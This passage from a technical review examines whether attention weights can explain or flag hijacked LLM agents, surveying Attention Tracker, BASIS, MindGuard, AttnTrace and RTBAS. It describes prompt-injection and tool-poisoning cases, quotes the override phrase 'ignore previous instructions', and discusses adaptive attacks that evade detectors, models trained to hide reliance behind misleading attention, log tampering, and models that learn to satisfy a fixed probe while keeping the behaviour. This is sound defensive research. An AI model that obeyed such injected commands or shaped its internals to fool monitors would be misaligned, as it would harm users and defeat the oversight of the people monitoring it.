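Call order alone is highly informative because shop tasks follow a routine: the agent looks up a customer, then looks up an order, then changes that order. Adding hidden states to call order and tool names improved the AUROC by 0.041, a small but statistically clear gain. The probe reached a higher AUROC, 0.986, on calls linked only through other calls, though Sun and Kazakov warn that the comparison cases there may have been easier.

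They also replaced the hidden state at an earlier call with one from a run that had different links. The probe's reading at a later call shifted slightly towards the other run, but the agent's next call never changed. So the hidden states contained information about the links, but this experiment gave no evidence that the agent used it.

A more basic limit for an investigation is that the probe's labels come from a text search that anyone with the log could run. That search would immediately trace the address in the forwarding call to the stranger's email. The labels also miss influence that involves no copied text. If the email persuaded the agent to send a file whose name and recipient both came from elsewhere, no shared string would link the email to the call that sent the file.

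### When the cause is several steps back

Suppose the inbox agent keeps a memory file, and an old entry says that suppliers are happier when documents go out the same day. The agent reads the entry at the start of the task and writes a plan to "handle document requests first". After opening the stranger's email, it notes "next, send the invoice". When it then writes the tool call, it attends mostly to that note. The memory entry may be why the agent sent the invoice, but it receives almost no attention during the call because the plan already incorporates it.

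*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) calls this failure provenance collapse. In its example, an airline agent tells a customer that "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". Attribution from that sentence gives the highest score to the tool result confirming the cancellation, which contains nothing about insurance. The claim came from an earlier judgement in which the agent combined the customer's stated health reason with an insurance entry in the booking record.

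Their remedy is to repeat the attribution one step at a time. The program scores all the earlier turns of the conversation and selects up to three of the highest-scoring ones. If one of these is the agent's own message, the program scores the turns before that message to explain it. If it is a tool result, the program goes back to the call that requested it. Each trail stops when it reaches something the user or the system instructions supplied.

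*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) makes a similar argument at the level of single tokens. Existing methods score the influence of the prompt on each generated token but leave out the influence of earlier generated tokens on later ones. Invented numbers show how much this can matter. Say the forwarding call gets 0.70 of its score from the agent's note, 0.05 from the email and 0.25 from the user's request, and the note gets 0.80 from the email and 0.20 from the request. Passing the note's share back to its own sources gives

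$$\text{email} = 0.05 + 0.70 \times 0.80 = 0.61, \qquad \text{request} = 0.25 + 0.70 \times 0.20 = 0.39.$$

The email rises from last place to first. Like attention rollout, this calculation is only as good as the scores that go into it.

On four open models, step-by-step tracing found 82% to 94% of the original sources, compared with 11% to 38% for attribution in a single step. A trace that visits more turns will find more sources, but with the two best attention-based methods, tracing also improved a stricter score that penalises wrong links, by 23 to 44 points out of 100.

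These figures do not establish what caused an action. Tang and colleagues used language models, with some human checking, to decide from the transcripts where each claim had come from. Their airline and shop conversations came from GPT-4.1, whose attention weights they could not read, so they measured attention by running the transcripts through open models that had not taken the actions themselves. This kind of tracing is good for finding possible causes in a long log, but an investigator would then have to test them.

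### Sentences that change the outcome

To find out whether the memory entry mattered, an investigator has to make the model write the later steps again without it. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Thought Anchors* with a 14-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing. They studied 20 of its solutions to 10 hard mathematics problems, and the solutions averaged 144 sentences.

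For each sentence $S$, they had the model continue 100 times from just after the sentence, and 100 times from just before it, so that it could write a different sentence $T$ there. They discarded continuations where $T$ meant much the same as $S$. The importance of $S$ is then

$$D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\,p(\text{answer} \mid T \text{ in place of } S)\;\|\;p(\text{answer} \mid S)\,\bigr],$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions of final answers are.

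In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four and got 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. After twelve sentences that led towards the wrong answer, the model wrote that it could convert the number to decimal first. Continuations that included this sentence were much more likely to end with 19. A common shortcut is to interrupt the model after each sentence and make it answer at once. This method missed the sentence's importance because the model had not yet done the conversion.

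Across the 20 solutions, sentences that made plans or expressed doubt mattered more than calculations. The calculations were necessary, but once the model had a plan, it would usually have done them anyway. An agent's tool calls may work the same way. When the inbox agent writes "next, send the invoice", the call may already be almost certain because of the plan it wrote before opening any email.

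Bogdan and colleagues checked whether attention could be used to find the important sentences with less computation than resampling. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate the attention from later text on a few earlier sentences. These heads tended to attend to the same sentences, and they attended more to plans, doubts and checks than to calculations, which is similar to the resampling results.

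For individual sentences, however, the agreement was weak. The attention a sentence got from receiver heads had an average rank correlation of 0.22 with its effect on later sentences, measured by resampling. The correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 solutions, so the relationship is real, but it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the rankings. A sentence's position also affects how much attention it can receive. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that receiver heads may still be useful because reading them takes little computation. Their attention scores could help someone decide which sentences to resample first.

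Disabling receiver heads gave a similarly modest result. The intact model solved 64.1% of a set of problems. With 512 of its 1,920 heads disabled, it solved 27.7% if they were receiver heads and 37.3% if they were other heads from the same layers. With 256 disabled, the figures were 48.8% and 52.7%, too close to tell apart.

They also tried blocking all attention to one sentence and measuring how the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. Although this is an intervention, its results had an average rank correlation of only 0.20 with the resampling results, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, partly because the two methods measure different effects. Blocking attention leaves the intervening text unchanged, so it mainly measures a sentence's direct effect, whereas resampling also includes the effect of everything the sentence led the model to write afterwards. In the memory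 example, blocking attention to the entry while the agent writes the call might change almost nothing, even though the agent would have written a different plan without the entry.

Random variation in the resampling also lowers the correlation, and blocking attention puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Bogdan and colleagues consider 0.20 substantial under those conditions. The low agreement is not entirely due to attention, but an investigator would still not know which method to believe about a particular sentence.

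Resampling can also show that a step made a later one less likely. In a problem about page numbers, a sentence that added up a total lowered the probability of a later recheck by 0.22. An attention record cannot show this because it covers only the text the model wrote, not a check it didn't make.

### Long agent runs

In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,351 agent runs, including 532 with harmful actions. For each run, they labelled one earlier component as the main cause of the final action. In one example, an instruction in the agent's stored memory leads it to disclose banking records several tool calls later.

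They tested leave-one-out and an incremental method, neither of which uses attention. The incremental method reveals the run one component at a time and measures how much each addition raises the probability of the action. The table gives the share of harmful actions for which each method ranked the labelled cause first.

| Position of the labelled cause | Number of runs | Leave-one-out | Incremental |
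|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately before the action | 189 | 85.2% | 41.3% |
| Further back | 342 | 36.8% | 30.1% |
| All runs | 531 | 54.1% | 34.1% |

"Further back" usually means only a few components, since the average distance was between two and four in every group of runs. Even that distance cut the success of leave-one-out by more than half. Always attributing the action to the component just before it would have been right in 189 of 531 runs (35.6%), slightly better than the incremental method.

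Some runs also have labels for the steps between the cause and the action. Chen and colleagues distinguish steps that spread an attacker's influence from steps that carried out the harmful action. With three guesses per run, leave-one-out found 64% to 90% of the steps that carried out the action but only 21% to 29% of those that spread the influence. We would expect this if later steps already contained the information from earlier ones.

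The labels are open to dispute because language models assigned and checked most of them, and Chen and colleagues accept that some runs have other plausible explanations. Choosing a single main cause is also partly a judgement when a memory entry, a plan and an email all contributed. Still, many studies use leave-one-out to grade attention. If it misses causes from a few steps back, an attention score that agrees with it could be wrong about the same cases.

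### What the model already knew

Attention weights cover only the text in the context. An agent's actions also depend partly on what the model learned in training, which is stored in its parameters, where attention heads cannot attend to it. The weights sum to 1 even when the model answers entirely from what it learned in training, so the record always shows attention to some piece of text.

Deletion has a related problem, because removing a passage doesn't remove the same knowledge from the model. If deleting a passage has no effect, the passage may have been irrelevant, or the model may have already learned the same information in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* tested whether attribution scores can be used to distinguish these cases. The researchers further trained three models on a set of cybersecurity texts, then asked them questions. Each question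 came with six passages, three from those texts and three from texts not used in the extra training.

The researchers kept only questions that a model could answer without any passages after the extra training but not before it. They then used the scores of four attribution methods, including ContextCite, to label each passage as either learned by the model or new to it. The best result was 52% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

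None of the four methods uses attention weights, so this does not test attention directly. The researchers also had to devise their own rules for turning scores into labels. A better rule might help, but on the two models where they varied the cut-off, the scores did little better than chance at any cut-off. Extra training on a few texts may also differ from how a model learns most of what it knows.

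In the invoice case, the stranger's address probably didn't come from training, but training probably did make the agent inclined to treat "please forward the invoice" as an instruction. The attention record can show that the model drew on that sentence, but not why the sentence affected it that way. An investigator can look for the influence of training by giving the same context to another model or to an earlier version of the same one. If one model is likely to forward the invoice and the other is not, the difference must come from the models themselves, even if both attend to the email equally.

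## Using attention as an alarm for hijacked agents

An attention record that cannot explain an action may still be useful as an alarm. In the invoice case, software could have checked the attention weights before the forwarding call ran and held the call back if the pattern looked wrong. An alarm only needs a signal that differs between hijacked and ordinary calls, even if that signal doesn't cause the hijacking. The test for an explanation is stricter, because changing the text it cites as the cause should change the action.

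An alarm can therefore detect hijacking well without correctly explaining why the agent acted. A correct explanation may also not be enough to detect hijacking, because proof that the stranger's email caused the forwarding call would not show whether the sender was entitled to ask for it.

### How Attention Tracker works

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) describes a "distraction effect". In an ordinary prompt, certain attention heads at the last token attend mainly to the instruction the model should follow. When the accompanying data contains a command such as "ignore previous instructions", those heads attend to the command instead. On Llama-3-8B, attack types that succeeded more often also drew more attention away from the original instruction.

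Their detector measures this shift with a focus score. Let $A(I)$ be the attention a head gives to the instruction and $A(D)$ the attention it gives to the data. The score is

$$\text{FS} = \frac{A(I)}{A(I) + A(D)}.$$

The original paper uses $A(I)$ alone, but Kawasaki and Lee found that the published code divides it by the sum of the attention to the instruction and the attention to the data. A head that gives 0.06 of its attention to "summarise my inbox" and 0.02 to the emails therefore has a focus score of 0.75, even though the other 0.92 goes to formatting and other text.

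Only some heads show the effect, so Hung and colleagues choose them in advance. They take 30 sentences written by GPT-4, pair them with an instruction to say a random word, and make an attacked copy of each by adding "ignore previous instruction and say" some other word. They then keep a head if

$$\mu_{\text{clean}} - 4\sigma_{\text{clean}} > \mu_{\text{attack}} + 4\sigma_{\text{attack}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that head's score. For example, suppose a head averages 0.80 on clean prompts and 0.40 on attacked ones. With standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04, the two sides are 0.68 and 0.56, so the method keeps the head. If both standard deviations are 0.06, the sides are 0.56 and 0.64 and the method drops it.

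The detector averages the scores of the chosen heads and raises an alarm if the average falls below a threshold. It reads the last token of the prompt, so it can raise the alarm before the model writes anything. Hung and colleagues call the method training-free, but Kawasaki and Lee point out that choosing heads from labelled examples is a form of training. Hung and colleagues also report that the same heads work across datasets and types of attack, though the datasets in their original tests were single prompts with no tool calls.

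### A command in the text or a command obeyed

*BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested Attention Tracker on six open models and four tasks, including translation and judging a text's sentiment. Attention Tracker detected injected instructions with an AUROC of 1.000 on every model. But models often ignore injected instructions. On the sentiment task, Qwen3-8B resisted 322 of 500 attacks when its own instructions had no special protection, and all 500 when they included strong warnings. Attention Tracker rejected all the prompts in which the model resisted the attack, even though the model would have handled them correctly.

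An alarm that sounds whenever an inbox contains a command shows that the command is there, not that the agent acted on it. It would also have sounded if the agent had read the stranger's email, ignored it and forwarded the invoice because of the company's standing instructions. An investigator who took the alarm as an explanation would then wrongly blame the email.

BASIS uses nearly the same ratio as Attention Tracker, but computes it for every head and passes the results to two simple classifiers. The presence classifier learns to detect injections from clean and attacked prompts. The outcome classifier learns from attacked prompts only, and predicts whether the model will obey the injection. BASIS rejects a prompt when both scores are high. On attacked prompts, the outcome classifier predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.707 for the presence score.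 On the sentiment task, BASIS reduced unnecessary rejections from 100% to between 0% and 12.4%, depending on how the instructions were worded. At most 3.8% of all attacks both passed the check and succeeded.

The improvement comes mainly from training on outcomes. A single classifier trained on all the prompts to predict whether an attack would succeed did almost as well as the pair, with an AUROC of 0.949.

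The two BASIS classifiers also rely on largely different heads. For Qwen3-8B, the presence classifier used about 10 heads per task, while the outcome classifier typically used 100 to 300. A picture showing only the few heads that react most clearly to the stranger's command would therefore omit most of the heads that help predict whether the agent obeys it. Qin and colleagues did not disable or patch the outcome classifier's heads, so those heads may predict obedience without causing it. Their tasks also involved no tools.

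### MindGuard and poisoned tool descriptions

*MINDGUARD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for tool poisoning, an attack that hides an instruction in a tool's description. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard under which the agent's software copies each tool's description into the context. Suppose a user asks for a new folder, and the description of an unrelated tool says that the agent must read the user's private login key before creating any folder. The agent then calls the file-reading tool. The poisoned tool never runs, so a log of tool calls contains only the user's request and the file read.

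MindGuard checks such a call in four steps:

1. It treats the user's request, each tool description and each earlier tool result as sources, and represents them as nodes in a graph. The new call becomes two further nodes, one for the text up to and including the tool's name and one for the values of the arguments. Copying an argument produces strong attention, which could otherwise drown out the weaker signal about the choice of tool.
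2. It combines the attention weights from all layers, giving the middle layers the most influence, and filters out sinks. To find them, it takes the 80 tokens that receive the most attention and removes any whose attention comes almost equally from many positions. An important word usually gets its attention from only a few.
3. It links each source $s$ to each part $t$ of the call. The strength of a link is the sum of the squared attention weights:

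$$w(s,t) = \sum_{i \in t}\sum_{j \in s} a_{ij}^2 .$$

4. For each tool $s$ that the agent did not call, it divides that tool's link by the links from the user's request $u$ and from the description $c$ of the tool the agent did call:

$$\alpha_{s,t} = \frac{w(s,t)}{w(u,t) + w(c,t)} .$$

If the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, MindGuard blocks the call and names $s$ as the poisoned tool.

Squaring the weights before adding them reduces the advantage that long documents get from having more tokens. In the earlier example, a 3,000-token newsletter with an average weight of 0.0001 had a larger total than a 60-token email with an average of 0.002. If every token has the average weight, the squares add up to 0.00003 for the newsletter and 0.00024 for the email, so the email ranks first with a total eight times as large.

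The ratio divides the strength of a link that should not be influencing the agent by the combined strength of the links that should. Suppose the agent calls the forwarding tool, and the links from the request and the forwarding tool's description have strengths of 0.35 and 0.25, which add up to 0.60. A calendar tool with a link of 0.03 then has a ratio of 0.05, which is unremarkable. If the calendar tool's description contains a hidden order to copy invoices to an outside address, its link might be 0.90 and its ratio 1.5.

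Wang and colleagues tested MindGuard on five open models, two of them both with and without written reasoning. They scored it by average precision, which summarises the share of alarms that are real across all possible thresholds. Average precision was 94% to 99% when they compared hijacked calls with clean calls, which had no poisoned description in the context. It was 82% to 98% when they compared hijacked calls with harder cases, in which the model had read a poisoned description and ignored it. The table shows one setting for each model.

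| Model | Clean calls | Harder calls | Share of hijacked calls in the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.4% | 93.4% | 8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.0% | 87.1% | 8% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.4% | 81.6% | 13% |
| Gemma2-9B | 99.2% | 94.7% | 18% |
| Phi-4 (with reasoning) | 98.2% | 96.8% | 77% |

The harder test matters more for an investigation because it measures whether attention can separate commands the model obeyed from commands it only read. The results there are good but uneven. A detector that guessed at random would have an average precision equal to the share of hijacked calls, shown in the last column. That share is higher for Phi-4 than for Gemma, so Phi-4's 96.8% is less impressive than Gemma's 94.7%. The clean calls came from a different dataset, so some of the success on them may reflect differences between the datasets.

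Wang and colleagues calculated that MindGuard identified the poisoned tool in 95% to 100% of cases, counting only attacks it had already detected. At a strict threshold of 0.9, it detected 87.4% of the attacks on Qwen3-8B with reasoning. If its 97% attribution accuracy for that model also held at that threshold, MindGuard would detect and correctly trace about 85% of them. Each test context also contained only one poisoned tool.

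Quiet attacks produce lower ratios. In one example, a poisoned description told the same model to add 25 to the longitude of every driving destination, and the model did so. The ratio was 0.38, so a threshold of 0.9 would have missed it. A threshold of 0.3 would have caught it but raised the false-alarm rate on clean calls from 0.4% to 8.2%.

Wang and colleagues concede that attention is not strictly causal and say they use it as a practical signal. They also offer a proof that any call passing the check meets a formal standard of security. But the proof defines a tool's influence as its attention link, so it guarantees only that the link was weak. As in Chen's reading from the finished call, MindGuard's weights come from tokens the model wrote after it had started to act, so they may partly reflect copying from the poisoned description.

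This ratio would probably miss the problem in the invoice case, because it detects excessive attention to the descriptions of uncalled tools, and the stranger's instruction arrived in an email, which is a tool result. MindGuard's graph includes tool results, so a developer could add them to the check. But agents often have good reason to use a tool result. An agent must attend to an email to answer it properly, so a high ratio would be normal in that case.

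### Tracing a bad output to its source

Some methods are used after someone already knows that an output was bad. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng et al., 2025) splits a long context into passages of about 100 words and ranks them by the attention they receive from the output. It averages only the five most-attended tokens in each passage, so that padding does not hide a short command. When several passages contain the same command, the model's attention is divided among them and each one looks less important. *AttnTrace* therefore repeats the measurement on 30 random selections of the passages, which often leave out some of the duplicates.

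In one test, an attacker placed the same instruction three times in a context that averaged about 11,000 words. The attack succeeded in 77% of cases. After the researchers removed the five passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, it succeeded in 1%. Removing the passages gave good causal evidence, but the researchers used attention only to choose which ones to remove.

In a variation of the test, the researchers used the attention weights of Llama-3.1-8B to trace outputs written by GPT-5, whose own attention weights are not available. Removing the five passages that ranked highest reduced the attack's success on GPT-5 from 60% to zero. Llama's attention weights were enough to identify the text responsible, even though they cannot be a record of why GPT-5 wrote what it did. An injected command may simply attract attention in any language model that processes it together with the output it was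 meant to produce.

### From short prompts to agents

Kawasaki and Lee later tested Attention Tracker on agents. They used part of AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides attacks in the tool results of simulated agents, and treated the user's task as the instruction and the tool result as the data. Memory limits restricted them to 51 samples from a banking agent and an agent for the chat service Slack. They also tested Attention Tracker on two other collections with tools or emails and on deepset, a collection of short single-turn prompts.

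For comparison, they built a classifier called AttnDA, which uses the focus scores of all heads. Apart from a small term that keeps the calculation stable, its score is

$$g = \sum_{\ell,h} \frac{\mu_{\text{attack}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{attack}} + \sigma^2_{\text{clean}}}\; \text{FS}^{(\ell,h)},$$

with a separate mean and variance for each head. A head whose focus on the instruction falls during attacks gets a negative coefficient, one whose focus rises gets a positive coefficient, and a noisy head counts for little. The table gives the average AUROC over five models. "Synthetic" means that the researchers fitted the method to the same kind of short artificial examples as Hung and colleagues had used, and "own data" means that they fitted it to other examples from the collection in that row.

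| Test collection | Attention Tracker, synthetic | Attention Tracker, own data | AttnDA, synthetic | AttnDA, own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (single prompts) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| AgentDojo subset | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| InjecAgent (tool results) | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

Attention Tracker fell from 0.97 on single prompts to an average of 0.57 on AgentDojo, which is close to guessing. Its AgentDojo scores ranged from 0.39 for Qwen2-1.5B to 0.83 for Gemma 2 9B. AttnDA reached 0.94 on AgentDojo after training on AgentDojo examples, but only 0.62 to 0.65 after training on any of the other collections or on the synthetic examples. The attention weights in these agent tasks therefore contained a usable signal, but a detector needed training on similar tasks to find it.

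Long tool results are one likely reason for the drop. Suppose the user's request gets 0.06 of a head's attention and a short, harmless document gets 0.02, for a focus score of 0.75. If the agent instead reads a long list of transactions that gets 0.18, the score falls to 0.25 without any attack. A short document containing an injection might produce the same score. Kawasaki and Lee found that, on Llama-3-8B, the AgentDojo inputs were much longer than the deepset ones, and the scores of clean and attacked inputs largely overlapped.

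AttnTrace provides separate evidence that Attention Tracker works less well in long contexts. In the same long contexts as before, Attention Tracker detected the simplest attack with an AUROC of 0.70. When Wang, Geng and colleagues first used AttnTrace to pick out three suspicious passages and gave Attention Tracker only those, the AUROC rose to 0.95. AttnTrace takes about 10 to 20 seconds per case, which is acceptable in an investigation but slow for checking every tool call.

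Length cannot be the only problem, because Attention Tracker still scored only 0.62 when Kawasaki and Lee chose its heads using AgentDojo itself. The other problem is that its selection rule keeps only heads that give a smaller share of their attention to the user's task when the tool result contains an attack. In Qwen2-1.5B, 41.7% of heads gave the task a larger share, so the rule discards them. These heads accounted for 27.1% of AttnDA's total squared coefficients, compared with at most 3.6% in any other collection.

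The coefficients learned from AgentDojo also had almost nothing in common with those learned elsewhere. Their cosine similarity was between 0.06 and 0.17, where identical patterns would score 1. Two random resamplings of the AgentDojo training data gave coefficients with a similarity of 0.80, so noise alone does not explain the difference. Attacks in these agent tasks seem to affect different heads, so an investigator who relied on a list of "injection heads" from short prompts would probably examine the wrong ones.

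These findings rest on little data. Resampling the test examples puts the 0.94 figure in a range of roughly 0.84 to 1.00, which excludes the uncertainty from having so few training examples. The signs of about a quarter of the heads in Qwen2-1.5B flipped too often between resamplings to be trusted. All five models are small and date from 2024, so the result is more a warning about transfer than an estimate of how well attention alarms would work on today's agents. Classifiers that read the final layer's hidden states also transferred poorly, scoring 0.91 on AgentDojo after training on it but 0.54 to 0.59 after training on the other collections.

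An operator also has to replace the alarm when the model changes, because useful heads differ from one model to the next. LEMON, a monitor built by Bar-Shalom and colleagues, is designed to avoid this. It treats the text as a graph, with tokens as nodes and attention weights as links, and its output doesn't depend on the order of the heads within a layer. It can therefore run on a model that has no labelled examples. Across 16 models and six datasets, it beat the strongest alternative by up to 14 AUROC points on models it had not been trained on. It has been tested on detecting false statements and jailbreaks, in which users persuade a model to produce forbidden content, but not on detecting hijacked agents.

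### When hijackings are rare

If hijackings are rare, most alarms will be false even when the detector is accurate. Suppose one tool call in 1,000 is hijacked, and a detector catches 95% of hijacked calls and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. Out of 100,000 calls, it would flag 95 of the 100 hijacked ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary ones, so about 98% of its alarms would be false.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
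|---|---|---|
| Hijacked | 95 | 5 |
| Ordinary | 4,995 | 94,905 |

The detector flags 5,090 calls, of which 95 are real attacks, or about 1.9%. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each alarm would need about 170 hours to find them. In general, if a share $r$ of calls is hijacked, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, the chance that a flagged call is hijacked is

$$\frac{d\,r}{d\,r + f(1-r)} .$$

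The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.095%, or roughly one ordinary call in 1,050, for half the alarms in this example to be real. False alarms also accumulate over long tasks. At the 5% rate, an agent that made 50 ordinary calls to finish one request would have a 92% chance of triggering at least one false alarm, if false alarms were independent.

AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are, and average precision can be far higher in a test than in use if the test contains many attacks. A test also needs many clean calls to show that false alarms are rare. At a threshold of 0.9, MindGuard caught 91.2% of the attacks on Qwen3-8B and raised no false alarms on 479 clean calls. That is an excellent result, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. At that rate, 100,000 calls would produce about 600 false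 alarms and 91 real ones, so about one alarm in eight would be real. Showing that the rate was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean calls without a false alarm.

The same alarm is more likely to be correct when there is already reason for suspicion. If an investigator sees a one in three chance that the stranger's email hijacked the agent before looking at the attention record, an alarm from the example detector raises that chance to about 90%. But this calculation assumes that the 5% false-alarm rate applies to calls like this one. The rate may well be higher for calls that send a document to an address found in an email, because the agent has to attend to the email even when the request is legitimate.

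One way to handle false alarms is to run a more computationally intensive test on only the flagged calls. This test deletes or weakens the suspect text and runs the step again. Testing the 5,090 flagged calls takes about a twentieth of the work of testing all 100,000, but it cannot catch the five attacks that did not trigger the alarm.

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead designed *RTBAS* so that mistakes by its attention screener reduce convenience more than security. Developers first label each stretch of text as trusted or untrusted. Before the agent acts, the screener estimates which stretches the next action depends on. If it picks only trusted text, the software hides all the untrusted text and the agent chooses its action using only the trusted text. If it picks untrusted text and the agent then tries to use a sensitive tool, the software asks the user to confirm.

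If the screener wrongly classifies the stranger's email as irrelevant, the agent never receives it. The agent may fail to finish the user's task, but it won't send the invoice on the stranger's orders. If the screener wrongly classifies the email as relevant, the user has to answer an unnecessary question.

This screener also gets its evidence from a different model than the one that acted. The agent in the tests ran on GPT-4o, while the screener multiplied attention weights by gradients in Phi-3-mini, a much smaller open model, and passed the results to a small trained network. The network was 81% accurate on test data, which would be poor for an explanation but is tolerable for screening. In 37 tasks involving private data, the system asked for unnecessary confirmation 16.2% of the time, compared with 8.1% when a language model judged the dependencies directly. Zhong and colleagues note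 that the protection depends on correct labels. In one AgentDojo test, the injected command was inside text labelled as the user's own, so the system did not track it.

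## When the attention evidence can be manipulated

Most tests of attention alarms use attacks designed to control the agent, not to fool the alarm. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) ran Attention Tracker on two recent open models, with 2,000 attacks on each. It separated successful attacks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.949 on a Qwen model and 0.887 on a Gemma model. For attacks that the models resisted, the AUROC was 0.691 and 0.636, so in this test the score tracked whether the model obeyed a command more closely than whether a command was present. Some of the attacks came from an adversary who could see whether the model obeyed but not the detector's score. In a dispute over a forwarded invoice, several parties might want to influence that score.

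### Who could make the record misleading

Whoever trains the model controls how it distributes its attention. A developer could produce an agent that acts on strangers' emails while attending mainly to the user's request. The log would record the agent's real attention weights, but an investigator would wrongly conclude that the email had played little part. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to give little attention to words they still relied on, usually with little loss of accuracy. People who saw the weights wrongly judged that gender had not affected the predictions. The models were small and only three people judged them, but the result is a serious problem for a company that offers attention weights as proof that its hiring software ignores gender.

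Someone who writes text that the agent reads controls much less. The stranger can choose the words of the email, but needs some knowledge of the model or the detector to manipulate the score. If the attempt works, the detector raises no alarm and the investigator concludes that the email was harmless. Text that attracts attention without affecting the action could also make an innocent sender look responsible.

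Whoever keeps the log can manipulate the evidence with only access to the stored files and no knowledge of the model. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists altering or deleting logs after an incident among the threats to such records, along with incomplete capture of what agents communicate. If the company removes the stranger's email from the stored context, anyone who runs that context through the model will get real attention weights for the wrong text and will conclude that the agent forwarded the invoice without having read the email.

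### Does pressure on the score make it fail?

The argument against trusting attention evidence that can be manipulated is that a model can produce the same behaviour with different attention patterns. Pressure on an attention score can therefore change the score without changing the influence it is supposed to measure. A score that was accurate when nobody was trying to change it may become inaccurate once somebody is.

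Different attention weights can give a head the same output, but Wiegreffe and Pinter's results on the diabetes records showed that this freedom has limits. It is also mainly available to whoever trains the model. A sender cannot set any weights and has to find words that produce the action while keeping the detector's score low. Only experiments can show whether such words exist, and the answer may differ between models and detectors.

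Pressure to reduce alarms can make the score stop tracking influence, even if nobody intends it. Imagine two updates to the inbox agent that each cut true alarms from 100 a week to 50. One halves the number of injected commands the agent obeys. The other leaves that number unchanged but shifts the agent's attention so that the detector misses half the cases. A company that keeps whichever update reduces alarms can't tell the two apart, and after many updates it may have few alarms and an agent that is as easy to hijack as before.

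In tests, attackers who knew about the detector could evade it, though how often varied. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) found that Attention Tracker had a perfect AUROC of 1.00 on ordinary attacks but missed 66% to 100% of attacks designed with the detector in mind. BASIS was harder to evade. Qin and colleagues report that the share of successful attacks it caught fell from 94.0% to 73.3% in the hardest test, and that it blocked every successful attack in the others.

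The adversary was not responsible for all of Attention Tracker's misses. On one of the two benchmarks, the detector had already missed 69% of ordinary attacks despite its perfect AUROC. AUROC measures only ranking, while an alarm needs a threshold. For example, if clean prompts have a focus score of 0.8, attacks score 0.6 and the alarm sounds below 0.5, the ranking is perfect but the alarm never sounds. On the other benchmark, the detector had missed no ordinary attacks, so the adversary explains the failure there. The BASIS figure is rough because it comes from 45 successful attacks, of which the detector missed 12.

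Against this argument, some changes to attention also remove the text's effect on the output. Gupta and Tembey point out that a model has to use information from an email to follow an instruction in it, so it must attend to the email at least somewhat. Wang and colleagues' tests of AttnTrace support this reply. They found it hard for a text to control the output while attracting little attention, and their tracing stayed accurate.

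This is good evidence that a sender cannot always have both. But AttnTrace has an easier task than an alarm, because it starts from an output already known to be bad and only has to rank the responsible text above the rest. Its developers also ran the test themselves and may have missed an attack. Jia and colleagues, who found the largest failures, were testing someone else's detector. The reply is even weaker against whoever trains the model, because training can change both where a head attends and what the model does with the information the head picks up.

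A sender who knows about the alarm wants a low score, so manipulation weakens the evidence from a silent alarm more than the evidence from a sounding one. Suppose again that an investigator puts the chance of hijacking at one in three before looking at the record, and that the alarm wrongly flags 5% of ordinary calls.

| Share of hijacked calls the alarm catches | Chance of hijacking if it sounds | Chance of hijacking if it is silent |
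|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 3% |
| 20% | 67% | 30% |

The 20% is invented, but within the range Jia and colleagues found under pressure. At that rate, an alarm is still moderate evidence against the email, but the absence of an alarm is almost no evidence either way.

### Keeping the score out of training

Developers who plan to use an attention score as evidence should not train the model to improve that score. The recent evidence for this comes from probes that read hidden states, so it may not apply exactly to attention. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that models trained against a fixed probe quickly learn to satisfy it while keeping the behaviour it was meant to remove.

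In such cases, the information may still be in the model. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tried to stop an image model from using a photograph's background to identify a bird. With one method, the original background detector fell to an AUROC of 0.44 at the layer they changed, and a new detector of the same simple kind reached only 0.59, but a more flexible detector still scored above 0.98. Anyone relying on the simple detectors would have wrongly concluded that the model no longer represented the background at that layer.

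Some researchers think a complete ban on such training goes too far. The study that found fixed probes easy to evade also found that training with continually updated probes made models less harmful and more honest. A newly trained probe could still detect both properties about as well as before. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that the outcome depended on the training method. Fel and colleagues found that the original probe stayed largely reliable when training used its score only to decide which outputs to reward, without directly adjusting the internal values behind the score.

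These results reasonably support training against some probes, but they don't justify using the same, unchanged probe as evidence afterwards. For attention, the equivalent precaution is to keep the score used as evidence out of training and reselect its attention heads after each update. Selecting updates by their alarm counts would still put pressure on the score. Outsiders also can't easily verify that a developer took the precaution, and it doesn't prevent manipulation by a sender.

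### Checking a sample of verdicts by intervention

An operator can test some of the attention record's attributions by weakening or deleting the source and running the step again. Manipulation that changes only the attention score won't affect the result of this test. If the record gives the stranger's email little weight but the agent stops forwarding when the email is removed, the record was wrong about that call.

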